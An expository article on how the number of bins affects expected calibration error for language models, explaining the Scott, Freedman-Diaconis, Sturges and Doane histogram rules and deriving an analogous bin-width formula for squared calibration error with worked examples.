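# Choosing the number of bins in expected calibration error: do the Freedman-Diaconis and Scott rules work for language models?

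## What binned calibration error measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence in its answers departs from how often those answers are right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Likewise, when a language model assigns a 70% probability to each of a hundred answers, about seventy should be right.

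A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show a 70% success rate. Researchers therefore sort answers with similar probabilities into bins and compare the average probability in each bin with the fraction of answers that are correct. The resulting calibration error depends on how many bins they use. Scott in 1979, and Freedman and Diaconis in 1981, published rules for choosing a histogram's bin width from the data. Calibration error uses bins for a different purpose, so the rules may not carry over.

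### Scores, outcomes and the gap between them

Let $Z$ be the score (or confidence), the probability that a model assigns to its answer being right, a number from 0 to 1. Let $Y$ be the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The calibration curve gives the true share of right answers at each score,

$$g(z) = P(Y = 1 \mid Z = z),$$

and the calibration gap is the difference between that share and the score itself:

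$$r(z) = g(z) - z.$$

Suppose a model gives many answers a score of 0.9 and 72% of them are right. Then $g(0.9) = 0.72$ and $r(0.9) = -0.18$. A negative $r$ means the model is overconfident, and a positive $r$ means it is underconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a model perfectly calibrated when its accuracy at every score equals that score, so that about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

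Calibration in this sense is different from accuracy. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of a model that sees ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7. Its calibration error is zero, even though it cannot distinguish cats from anything else.

The true calibration error is the average size of the gap over the whole population of answers. It comes in an absolute form (L1) and a squared form (L2):

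$$\text{L1: } E\,|r(Z)| \qquad\qquad \text{L2: } E\,[\,r(Z)^2\,].$$

The L1 and L2 errors both give more weight to scores that the model produces often. The L2 error squares the gaps, so for a given L1 error it is larger when the gaps are uneven. For example, a model with a gap of 0.2 on every answer has an L1 error of 0.2 and an L2 error of 0.04. If the gap is instead 0.1 on half the answers and 0.3 on the other half, the L1 error is still 0.2 but the L2 error rises to 0.05.

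We cannot compute either quantity directly from a finite test set. When scores vary continuously, almost no two answers have the same score, so the success rate at a score of 0.8137, for example, is based on one answer or none.

### Twenty answers, sorted several ways

The usual way out is to cut the score scale into $B$ bins. Let $n$ be the number of answers in the sample and $n_b$ the number in bin $b$. The binned estimate is

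$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\,\bigr|,$$

and its squared version is

$$\text{ECE}_2 = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\bigr)^2.$$

In the absolute version, each bin contributes the absolute difference between its number of right answers and the sum of its scores, divided by $n$. This form is quicker to calculate by hand.

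This example uses twenty made-up answers. Twelve are right, with scores of 0.28, 0.36, 0.48, 0.52, 0.58, 0.64, 0.72, 0.76, 0.91, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.99. Eight are wrong, with scores of 0.12, 0.18, 0.24, 0.32, 0.42, 0.68, 0.93 and 0.97.

Start with two bins that meet at 0.5. The lower one holds eight answers with a mean score of 0.30, and three of them are right, an accuracy of 0.375. The upper one holds twelve answers with a mean score of 0.80, and nine are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The estimate is

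$$\frac{8}{20}\times 0.075 + \frac{12}{20}\times 0.05 = 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06.$$

That looks like a fairly well calibrated model. Now cut the same scale into five bins.

| Bin | Answers | Right | Mean score | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.050 |
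| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.67 | −0.28 | 0.085 |

The contributions add up to 0.20, more than three times the first figure, for the same answers. Most of the difference comes from the upper half of the scale. The six answers with scores from 0.52 to 0.76 include 1.1 more right answers than the sum of their scores, while the six above 0.9 include 1.7 fewer. A single wide bin combines these errors into a shortfall of only 0.6. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes this cancellation as a basic weakness of fixed bins, since a low value may reflect either good calibration or errors of opposite sign in the same bin.

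The squared version changes even more, from 0.00375 with two bins to 0.0473 with five. Some software takes the square root at the end, which gives 0.061 and 0.218 instead, so published "L2" values are not always on the same scale.

With a single bin, the mean score and the accuracy are both 0.60, so the estimate is exactly 0. With a separate bin for each answer, the estimate is 0.386. The second figure is nearly useless for judging the model, because each outcome is either 0 or 1 and always differs from a score in between. A perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer a score of 0.7 would get about 0.42 with one bin per answer.

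A reliability diagram plots the same calculation, with each bin's mean score on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration. For the five bins above, the first point is below the diagonal, with an accuracy of 0 at a score of 0.15. The next three are above it, with accuracies of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75. The last is well below it, with an accuracy of 0.67 at a score of 0.95. With two bins, the diagram has only two points, both close to the diagonal, and no longer shows the gap at high scores. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram also doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so the point for two answers looks the same as the point for six.

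All the bins so far are equal-width bins, which cover equal stretches of the score scale. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of answers instead, so their edges depend on the data. For the sample above, two equal-mass bins of ten answers each give 0.15, and five bins of four answers give 0.118. The estimate falls here as the number of bins rises because the new edges divide the answers in different places. The type of bin matters for real diagrams too. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) plots one model both ways. The model looks well calibrated with equal-mass bins, but with equal-width bins it looks badly calibrated for scores between 0.5 and 0.9.

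Equal-mass binning avoids nearly empty bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it for a language model on four-option multiple-choice questions, where very few scores fall below 0.25 and the lowest equal-width bins are almost empty. However, equal-mass binning loses resolution where answers are scarce, because each bin there must cover a wide range of scores.

A score that lands exactly on a bin edge can go into the bin below or the bin above. Both conventions are in use, and the choice can matter in a small sample. Pavlovic calculates an error of 0.104 for nine answers in five bins. Sorting the same answers into ten bins gives 0.176 if the answer with a score of 0.70 goes into the bin below the edge, and 0.236 if it goes into the bin above.

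Calibration error is unstable when computed from only nine or twenty answers, and usually more stable on larger tests. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recomputes the error of one model's published confidences on 1,065 items, averaged over groups of items. The error is 0.133, 0.143, 0.149 and 0.156 with 5, 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins, and 0.141 with 10 equal-mass bins. With all five choices, the model's original scores had higher error than two recalibrated versions. Going from 5 to 20 equal-width bins raised the reported error by about a sixth but did not change the ranking. This is somewhat reassuring for comparisons between methods, but not for estimates of the error's size.

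### Where 10, 15 and 20 come from

The use of ten bins goes back at least to 1920. Xenopoulos and colleagues trace it to a table of rain forecasts by the meteorologist Hallenbeck, and ten was a sensible number of bins for a table filled in by hand.

In 2015 Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, gave machine learning the formula for expected calibration error that most later work cites. They used ten bins in their experiments and gave no reason. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the bins were equal-width or equal-mass, as Nixon and colleagues also noticed. The paper is mainly about a method for correcting a model's scores. For that method, they considered bin counts in a range around the cube root of the sample size, supported by a theoretical result about histogram classifiers, but they did not apply this reasoning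 to the error measure.

Guo and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by choosing equal-width bins and reported their results with 15, again without giving a reason. They acknowledged that their result on one dataset might be partly due to "the particular binning scheme". The usual choices of 10, 15 and 20 are all conventions that nobody derived, and the origin of 20 is less clear than that of the other two. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, list all three as usual, but the two papers they cite for this used 10 and 15.

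These conventions now spread through software defaults, which differ between libraries. TorchMetrics' *Calibration Error*, a widely used implementation, defaults to 15 equal-width bins and the absolute form. TorchUncertainty's *CalibrationError* defaults to 10 bins. By default, scikit-learn draws reliability diagrams with 5 equal-width bins, though its *calibration_curve* documentation lists a new option for version 1.10 that sets the count to the cube root of the sample size, rounded up.

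Recent work on language models mostly uses ten bins. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a comparison of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, uses ten equal-width bins and warns that the results are sensitive to the choice. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) also uses ten for its main results, then checks them with fifteen bins and with a number of bins equal to the cube root of the sample size. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds an eleventh bin to the customary ten, reserved for scores of exactly 1, because language-model scores are very unevenly spread.

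### Two curves, two estimation problems

The histogram rules are for estimating a density, a curve $f(z)$ that describes how scores are distributed. The area under the curve between 0.8 and 1 is the share of answers with scores in that range. A histogram estimates this curve with a row of flat blocks. In the example, six of the twenty scores lie in the top fifth of the scale, so the block there has a height of $6/(20 \times 0.2) = 1.5$, three times that of the block over the lowest fifth.

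Any such estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. If we computed the estimate on many samples of the same size, bias would be the difference between the average estimate and the truth, and variance would measure how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Wide histogram bins increase bias because they flatten the peaks of the density in every sample, while narrow bins increase variance because each contains few scores, so its height changes a lot from sample to sample.

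A reliability diagram involves a similar tension, but it estimates a different curve, $g(z)$, which is how often answers are right at each score. Its noise comes from the outcomes. If the true success rate in a bin is 0.7, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / n_b}$, which is about 0.23 for a bin of four answers and 0.05 for a bin of a hundred. Estimating $g(z)$ is a regression of outcomes on scores. Kängsepp and colleagues show that the standard formula fits the calibration curve with a separate straight line segment of slope 1 in each bin, so it treats the gap $r(z)$ as constant within a bin.

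Bins therefore suit a calibration estimate when the gap between confidence and accuracy changes little within each bin, regardless of how the scores are distributed. Suppose most of a model's scores fall in a sharp peak near 0.97, and the model is overconfident by exactly 0.1 at every score. A histogram needs narrow bins to show the peak, but a single bin is enough to estimate the calibration error as 0.1, apart from sampling noise. If the scores are instead spread evenly and the gap varies between positive and negative, one bin describes the density completely but could miss all of the calibration error, because the positive and negative gaps can cancel.

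Standard displays plot the two curves separately. Guo and colleagues print a histogram of scores above each of their first reliability diagrams, and scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide places one underneath. Swapping right and wrong for all twenty answers in the example would raise the five-bin calibration error from 0.20 to 0.45 without changing the histogram. Scott's rule and the Freedman-Diaconis rule use only the scores, so they would return the same bin width in both cases.

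## How the Freedman-Diaconis and Scott rules set a bin width

Scott's rule and the Freedman-Diaconis rule are both meant to produce the histogram that is closest, on average, to the true density of the data. The best bin width depends on that density through a single number that measures how steep the density is. This number is unknown in advance, and the two rules differ only in how they estimate it.

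### The error of a histogram

Draw $n$ points independently from a density $f$ and sort them into bins of width $h$. If $v$ points fall in a bin, the histogram's height there is $v/(nh)$, the bin's share of the data divided by its width. Scott (1979), in *On optimal and data-based histograms*, judged the height $\hat f(x)$ by its squared distance from $f(x)$, averaged over repeated samples and added up along the whole scale:

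$$\text{IMSE} = \int E\,\bigl[\hat f(x) - f(x)\bigr]^2\,dx.$$

IMSE stands for integrated mean squared error. At each point $x$, the mean squared error is the variance of the histogram's height plus the square of its bias, so we can work out the two parts separately.

The variance comes from the random number of points in each bin. If a point lands in the bin with probability $p$, the count $v$ has variance $np(1-p)$ and the height has variance $p(1-p)/(nh^2)$. In a narrow bin, $p$ is close to $hf(x)$ and $1-p$ is close to 1, which leaves $f(x)/(nh)$. The area under $f$ is 1, so integrating over the scale gives

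$$\text{variance term} = \frac{1}{nh}.$$

The shape of the density has dropped out. Halving the bin width doubles this term, whatever the data look like.

The bias arises because a histogram is flat within each bin, while the density usually slopes. On average the block's height equals the mean of $f$ over the bin. Across a narrow bin $f$ is nearly a straight line, so this mean is the value of $f$ at the bin's midpoint. The block is therefore about right in the middle of the bin, too high at one edge and too low at the other. At a distance $u$ from the left edge the bias is $f'(x)(h/2 - u)$, where $f'$ is the slope of the density. Squaring it and integrating across the bin gives

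$$f'(x)^2 \int_0^h \Bigl(\frac{h}{2} - u\Bigr)^2 du = \frac{h^3}{12}\,f'(x)^2.$$

We can write this as $h^2/12$ times $f'(x)^2 h$. Adding up $f'(x)^2 h$ over all the bins approximates an integral, which we call $R$:

$$\text{squared-bias term} = \frac{h^2}{12}\,R, \qquad R = \int f'(x)^2\,dx.$$

$R$ is large for a density with narrow, steep peaks and small for one that rises and falls gently. Halving the bin width cuts the squared bias to a quarter. The total error is then approximately

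$$\text{IMSE} \approx \frac{1}{nh} + \frac{h^2}{12}\,R.$$

To find the lowest point, set the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero. This gives $-1/(nh^2) + hR/6 = 0$, and so

$$h^* = \left(\frac{6}{R\,n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Because of the cube root, the best width shrinks slowly as data accumulate. It takes eight times as many points to halve it.

Suppose a model's scores run from 0 to 1 with density $f(z) = 2z$, so that high scores are more common than low ones. The slope is 2 everywhere, so $R = 4$. With 1,000 scores, the best width is $(6/4000)^{1/3} \approx 0.114$, or about nine bins.

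| Bins | Width | Variance term | Squared-bias term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.0040 | 0.0208 | 0.0248 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.0090 | 0.0041 | 0.0131 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.0200 | 0.0008 | 0.0208 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.0400 | 0.0002 | 0.0402 |

At the best width, the variance term is always twice the squared-bias term, as the row for nine bins roughly shows. Their sum is $3/(2nh^*)$, which falls in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$. Kernel estimates replace the blocks with a smooth curve, and their error falls a little faster, in proportion to $n^{-4/5}$. Scott thought histograms would stay in use anyway because they are simple to compute and easy to understand.

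The error curve is fairly flat around its minimum. Scott worked out that a width of $c$ times the best one multiplies the error by

$$\frac{c^3 + 2}{3c}.$$

Making bins 20% wider than optimal raises the histogram's integrated mean squared error by less than 4%. The increase is 42% at half the optimal width and 67% at twice the optimal width. Scott therefore advised choosing a convenient round width near the formula's value instead of the exact value. A crude guess at $R$ can be good enough for the same reason.

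### Two guesses at the unknown steepness

The formula for $h^*$ requires $R$, but anyone who knew $R$ would already know a good deal about the density they were trying to estimate. Scott therefore calculated $R$ for a normal density, the bell curve, and used the result for other data too. The statistician John Tukey had suggested in another context that the normal curve be used as a reference standard, often but with caution.

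For a normal density with standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope at a distance $x$ from the mean is $-x f(x)/\sigma^2$. Squaring and integrating gives

$$R = \frac{1}{4\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma^3}.$$

Putting this into the formula for $h^*$ gives a width of $(24\sqrt{\pi})^{1/3}\,\sigma\,n^{-1/3}$. The constant works out at 3.49, and replacing $\sigma$ with the sample standard deviation $s$ produces Scott's rule:

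$$h = 3.49\,s\,n^{-1/3}.$$

The derivation assumes large samples, so Scott used simulation to check the formula on small ones. Scott computed the exact error for a range of bin widths on 1,000 simulated normal samples, then averaged the error for each width. The formula's widths were close to the best ones in the simulation for samples as small as 25, and the increase in error from a wrong width also followed the expression above.

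Two years later Freedman and Diaconis (1981), in *On the histogram as a density estimator*, recommended a width of twice the interquartile range, divided by the cube root of the sample size:

$$h = 2\,\text{IQR}\,n^{-1/3}.$$

The interquartile range of a normal distribution is 1.349 standard deviations, so for normal data the Freedman-Diaconis width is $2.70\,s\,n^{-1/3}$, about 23% narrower than Scott's. The two rules would agree on normal data if the Freedman-Diaconis rule multiplied the interquartile range by 2.59 instead of 2.

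For 1,000 normal points, the cube root of $n$ is 10, so Scott's rule gives a width of $0.349\,s$ and the Freedman-Diaconis rule gives $0.270\,s$. A normal sample of this size typically spans about 6.5 standard deviations, so Scott's rule produces roughly 19 bins and the Freedman-Diaconis rule 24. In Scott's own example, a simulated sample of 1,000 points has a standard deviation of 1.011, and the rule gives a width of 0.353. Scott's width is designed to minimize error for normal data, but by the error formula the narrower Freedman-Diaconis bins have only about 6% more error. Scott also remarked that many statisticians prefer narrower bins and smooth the rougher histogram by eye.

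The interquartile range is less sensitive than the standard deviation to a few points far from the rest. Suppose the 1,000 normal points have a standard deviation of 1, and ten of them move to a value of 20. The standard deviation rises to about 2.2, and Scott's width more than doubles to 0.78, even though the other 990 points have not changed. The interquartile range hardly changes, and the Freedman-Diaconis width stays at about 0.27. *Data-Based Choice of Histogram Bin Width* (Wand, 1997) replaces $s$ in Scott's formula with the smaller of $s$ and $\text{IQR}/1.349$.

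### How Scott's rule performs on non-normal data

Scott tested the rule on non-normal densities that were skewed, heavy-tailed or two-peaked. For each density, Scott calculated the best width from the true $R$ and divided it by the best width for a normal density with the same variance. A ratio below 1 means that the rule's bins are too wide.

The skewed densities were log-normal, with a long tail on one side. The rule's bins were too wide for them, but the difference was under 30% for a skewness of up to 1. Results for gamma densities were similar. For heavy tails, Scott used Student's $t$ densities, which look like a normal curve with more extreme values. The best width barely changed when the tails were only moderately heavy.

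The rule did worst on equal mixtures of two normal densities, where the ratio fell below 0.8 once the peaks were clearly separate. Scott warned that the rule may be inadequate for data with two distinct peaks.

Both rules make the bins much too wide when the data have two well-separated peaks. Take two equal normal peaks, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are 6 apart. Each peak is a normal curve scaled to half its height, and together they give $R \approx 0.071$, so the best width is $4.4\,n^{-1/3}$. The standard deviation of the whole sample is about 3.16, mostly because of the distance between the peaks. Scott's rule therefore gives $11.0\,n^{-1/3}$, which is 2.5 times too wide and multiplies the error by about 2.4. The Freedman-Diaconis rule does slightly worse, because the quartiles lie at the two centres, which makes the interquartile range 6 and the width $12\,n^{-1/3}$.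 The rule's resistance to outliers does not help, because neither peak is an outlier.

Scott found that the widths were generally too large for all these non-normal models, and suggested correcting them with factors read off the plotted ratios. One example used the ages of 301,785 Australian bridegrooms, which a statistics textbook had shown in three-year bins. The ages have a standard deviation of 7.97 years, so the rule gives a width of 0.41 years. Because the ages are strongly skewed (skewness 1.93), a correction factor of 0.43 reduces the width to 0.18 years. Scott concluded that the sample was large enough for bins of one year, or even three months if the recorded ages were precise enough.

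Both rules can also make bins too narrow, particularly on a scale with fixed ends. The density $f(z) = 2z$ from the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.236 and an interquartile range of 0.366. With 1,000 scores, Scott's rule gives a width of 0.082 and the Freedman-Diaconis rule 0.073, while the best width is 0.114. A normal curve with the same standard deviation rises and falls within a short distance, so it is steeper than the straight line it replaces, and a steeper density calls for narrower bins. The extra error is modest, about 10% for Scott's rule and 18% for the Freedman-Diaconis rule.

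More data do not correct a wrong guess at $R$. With the two peaks above, Scott's width is 2.5 times too large whether there are a thousand points or a million. Wand makes the same objection to rules of the form "a constant times $n^{-1/3}$" in general. They give about the right number of bins, but they are rough approximations and do not converge to the best width as the sample grows. Wand instead estimates $R$ from the data. This requires a kernel estimate with its own smoothing parameter, whose best value depends on another unknown feature of the density. The procedure eventually has to stop estimating and assume a normal curve, which Scott's rule does immediately. Two rounds of estimation before that assumption are enough for the relative error in the width to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

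Wand compared these versions on 500 simulated samples of 500 points from each of four densities: normal, strongly skewed, sharply peaked in the center, and two-peaked. The version with two rounds was most consistently close to the best width. It also clearly showed two peaks in the incomes of 7,201 British people in 1975. Scott's rule showed them less clearly, and the default setting of a statistical package popular at the time missed the second peak.

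### What the 1981 theorem requires

Scott's derivation required a density with two continuous and bounded derivatives. Freedman and Diaconis proved that the same width, $(6/(Rn))^{1/3}$, is the best one in large samples under weaker conditions. Their density lives on an interval, which can be finite, and has to meet four conditions there:

- $f$ is square-integrable, which means that the integral of $f(x)^2$ is finite. The density $1/(2\sqrt{z})$ on the scale from 0 to 1 fails, because it rises too fast near 0.
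- $f$ is absolutely continuous, so adding up its slope recovers the density itself. A density with a sudden jump inside the interval fails. A tent-shaped density passes despite its corner, although Scott's stricter conditions exclude it.
- $f'$ is square-integrable, which makes $R$ finite. The density $\tfrac{3}{2}\sqrt{z}$ on the same scale fails here, even though it is continuous and never exceeds 1.5, because it is infinitely steep at 0.
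- $f'$ is not zero everywhere, which makes $R$ greater than zero.

The last condition excludes the uniform density, as Knuth (2013) points out in *Optimal Data-Based Binning for Histograms*. If the density is flat, $R = 0$ and the formula for the best width divides by zero. This makes sense because a single bin already describes a flat density completely. Scores that pile up at the ends of the scale can break the other conditions.

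The theorem gives the best bin width for any density that meets the four conditions, but only in terms of $R$, whose value it does not provide. The rule of thumb replaces $(6/R)^{1/3}$ with twice the interquartile range. The theorem does not justify this substitution, which Freedman and Diaconis recommended on numerical evidence.

The rule can therefore give bins of a poor width even when a density meets all four of the theorem's conditions. The two distant normal peaks meet them, but the rule's bins are 2.7 times too wide. The rule also gives a width when the theorem does not apply. For 1,000 points spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the interquartile range is 0.5, so the rule gives a width of 0.1, or ten bins, although one would be enough. If at least half the data share one value, the interquartile range can be zero, and the rule then gives no usable width.

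Knuth's method doesn't need $R$. It treats the histogram as a model of the data made of flat steps and uses Bayesian probability to find the most probable number of steps given the data. Knuth tried it on 1,000 points from each of four densities. The method gave one bin for the uniform density and four for a density made of four steps. It gave 14 for a normal density, compared with roughly 19 from the Scott rule and 24 from the Freedman-Diaconis rule, and 52 for a density with three normal peaks on a flat background. Knuth describes the two rules as useful for single-peaked densities similar to the normal, but suboptimal for densities with several peaks.

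The balance between the two error terms is more general than either rule. *Optimal Binning for Small-Angle Neutron Scattering Data Using the Freedman-Diaconis Rule* (2025) derives it for a physics experiment that measures the intensity of scattered neutrons. Counting noise scales as $1/h$ and the distortion from wide bins as $h^2$, so the best width follows the same cube-root law. The constant depends on the curve and the source of the noise, so it has to be derived again for each new problem.

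### Sturges's and Doane's rules

An older family of rules counts bins directly. Sturges's rule of 1926 uses only the sample size:

$$k = 1 + \log_2 n.$$

The rule comes from an idealised histogram with $k$ bins, whose counts are the binomial coefficients. With 11 bins, the counts are 1, 10, 45, 120, 210, 252 and then the first five in reverse. They form a shape like a bell curve and add up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ points. In general, the counts add up to $2^{k-1}$, and solving $n = 2^{k-1}$ for $k$ gives the rule.

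No step of this argument measures or minimises an error. *The problem with Sturges' rule for constructing histograms* (Hyndman, 1995) shows that the argument doesn't determine a number of bins either, because any multiple of the binomial coefficients looks just as normal. Doubling every count in the example puts 2,048 points in the same 11 bins, but the rule gives 12. With other multiples, the same reasoning can produce any number of bins.

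Hyndman suggests that Sturges's rule is still used because it gives results similar to those of better-founded rules when $n$ is below about 200. It does worse on larger samples because its bin count grows with the logarithm of $n$, much more slowly than the cube root in Scott's rule. For 1,000 normal points, Sturges's rule gives 11 bins and Scott's gives about 19, and the error with Sturges's rule is roughly 35% higher. For a million points, the counts are 21 and about 280, and its error is nearly sixty times higher.

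Doane's modification of 1976 adds bins to Sturges's number when the data are skewed. In the version used by NumPy, a popular Python library for numerical work, the number of extra bins is

$$\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{|g|}{w}\right), \qquad w = \sqrt{\frac{6(n-2)}{(n+1)(n+3)}},$$

where $g$ is the skewness of the sample and $w$ is roughly how much that skewness would vary by chance in normal data. For 1,000 points with a skewness of 1, $w$ is 0.077 and the rule gives 15 bins instead of 11. The extra term is also a logarithm, so Doane's rule has too few bins in large samples as well, as Hyndman notes. It adds nothing when a sample has no skewness, even if the data form two distant peaks.

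Sturges's rule is still the default for histograms in R despite these objections. The NumPy documentation describes it as optimal for normal data, but the figures above seem to contradict this. In Wand's simulations, the package's default, a variant of Sturges's rule with rounded widths, gave bins that were too wide for all four densities. For 139 of the 500 normal samples, it gave a width of 1.0, more than twice the best value of about 0.44.

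NumPy's automatic setting uses the narrower of the widths from Sturges's rule and the Freedman-Diaconis rule. According to NumPy's documentation, the setting usually switches from Sturges's rule to the Freedman-Diaconis rule at around 1,000 points. That is about right for evenly spread data, but for normally distributed data the switch happens before the sample reaches 100. NumPy then divides the range of the data by the chosen width and rounds up to get the number of bins, so the final bins are often slightly narrower than the chosen width.

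Statisticians have not settled on a replacement. *Random irregular histograms* (2025) cites the number of competing rules as evidence that even equal-width bins have no standard method. Bins of unequal width can follow a density more closely by being narrow where it is steep and wide where it is flat. In 1979, Scott expected that they would reduce the error further, but thought the algorithms would be iterative and need the entire data set. Faster methods have since made unequal bins a practical alternative.

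## How the number of bins biases a calibration estimate

The number of bins biases a calibration estimate in two opposite ways. Wide bins make it too low because gaps of opposite sign cancel within a bin, and the amount lost is called the binning loss. Narrow bins make it too high because chance variation in each bin's accuracy adds to the measured gap, and the excess is called the noise bias. The best bin width for a histogram minimizes the sum of variance and squared bias, but the two effects in a calibration estimate have opposite signs, so they usually cancel at some width.

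### The histogram calculation repeated for calibration error

The derivation below is our own and not a published result. It follows Scott's steps, but for the squared calibration error with equal-width bins. Let the scores have density $p$ and each bin have width $h$.

Suppose first that the sample is unlimited, so that there is no noise. The true error averages $r(Z)^2$ over all answers, while the binned estimate averages $r(Z)$ within each bin and then squares it. The average of a set of squares exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so each bin loses exactly the variance of the gap inside it. Across a narrow bin the gap is nearly a straight line with slope $r'(z)$, and the scores spread almost evenly. Evenly spread scores have a variance of $h^2/12$, so the gap has a variance of $r'(z)^2h^2/12$. Averaging over all answers gives

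$$\text{binning loss} \approx \frac{h^2}{12}\,E\bigl[r'(Z)^2\bigr].$$

In a finite sample, a bin with $n_b$ answers and a true success rate $g$ has an observed accuracy that varies around $g$ with variance $g(1-g)/n_b$. On average this variance adds to the bin's squared gap. The estimate gives the bin a weight of $n_b/n$, so $n_b$ cancels and the bin adds $g(1-g)/n$. A bin of five answers therefore contributes as much noise bias as a bin of five hundred with the same success rate. Adding up the bins gives

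$$\text{noise bias} \approx \frac{V}{nh}, \qquad V = \int g(z)\bigl(1-g(z)\bigr)\,dz,$$

where the integral covers only the occupied part of the score scale. The density $p$ has dropped out, just as $f$ dropped out of the variance term for histograms. Together,

$$E[\text{ECE}_2] \approx E\bigl[r(Z)^2\bigr] - \frac{h^2}{12}\,E\bigl[r'(Z)^2\bigr] + \frac{V}{nh},$$

and the two biases cancel when

$$h^3 = \frac{12\,V}{n\,E[r'(Z)^2]}.$$

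We can check the noise bias against an exact formula from Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. Let $p_b$ be the probability that an answer falls in bin $b$, and let $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b^2$ be the mean and variance of $Y - Z$ there. Then

$$E[\text{ECE}_2] = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[\,p_b\,\mu_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}\bigl(1-(1-p_b)^n\bigr)\right].$$

The last factor is the probability that the bin holds at least one answer. Chatterjee and Barber apply this to a perfectly calibrated model with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. With $B$ equal-width bins, the average squared estimate is $B/(6n)$, apart from a correction for empty bins that matters only when $B$ is large compared with $n$. Our formula gives the same result, because $g(z) = z$, so $V = \int_0^1 z(1-z)\,dz = 1/6$, and $h = 1/B$. With 15 bins and 1,000 answers, the average squared estimate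 is 0.0025 for a model whose true error is zero. Its square root is 0.05, or five percentage points.

Our approximation of the binning loss also agrees with published results. For a gap whose slope never exceeds $L$, Chatterjee and Barber prove that the loss is at most $L^2/(4B^2)$. Our approximation is at most $L^2/(12B^2)$, a third of that. Their bound is larger because it covers the worst case, in which half of a bin's answers lie at each end, whereas we assume the answers are spread evenly. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) also finds a loss of order $1/B^2$ for calibration curves with a limited slope, and shows that this order cannot be improved.

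### What replaces the slope of the density

| | Histogram | Squared calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow bins | variance of $1/(nh)$ | noise bias of $V/(nh)$, which raises the estimate |
| Wide bins | squared bias of $h^2R/12$ | binning loss of $h^2E[r'(Z)^2]/12$, which lowers the estimate |
| Resulting width | $\bigl(6/(Rn)\bigr)^{1/3}$ | $\bigl(12V/(E[r'(Z)^2]\,n)\bigr)^{1/3}$ |
| Depends on | slope of the density | slope of the gap, and the success rates |

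The formula has a cube root, like the histogram formula, but it has 12 in place of 6 because we set the two biases equal. Minimising the sum of their sizes would give $6V$, the direct counterpart of the histogram formula.

The slope of the gap has replaced the slope of the density in the formula. This matters because a histogram rule can try to estimate $R$ from the scores alone, but the slope of the gap also depends on the outcomes. If the gap is the same at every score, $E[r'(Z)^2]$ is zero and the formula has no finite solution, so one bin is best.

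Matching the biases removes the average error, but the estimate still varies from one test set to the next. This variation depends much less on the number of bins than the bias does. Chatterjee and Barber prove a bound, independent of $B$, on how far the squared estimate deviates from its average. Bias is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing the number of bins.

### An example with 1,000 answers

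Suppose a model's scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and its gap is

$$r(z) = -0.4\,(z - 0.75).$$

The model is underconfident by 10 points at a score of 0.5, calibrated at 0.75 and overconfident by 10 points at a score of 1. The scores have a variance of $0.5^2/12 = 0.0208$, so the true squared calibration error is $0.16 \times 0.0208 = 0.0033$.

The calibration curve is $g(z) = 0.6z + 0.3$, which gives $V = 0.09$. The slope of the gap is $-0.4$ everywhere, so $E[r'(Z)^2] = 0.16$. With 1,000 answers,

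$$h^3 = \frac{12 \times 0.09}{1000 \times 0.16} = 0.00675,$$

and $h \approx 0.19$. That is 2.6 bins over the occupied half of the scale, so the nearest whole number is three.

| Bins from 0.5 to 1 | Binning loss | Noise bias | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0033 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.0029 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0035 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0041 |
| 10 | below 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 0.0051 |
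| 20 | below 0.0001 | 0.0036 | 0.0069 |

Both histogram rules give about ten bins here. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.144 and an interquartile range of 0.25, so the bin width is 0.0504 under Scott's rule and 0.05 under the Freedman-Diaconis rule. The resulting estimate averages 0.0051, about 50% higher than the true value.

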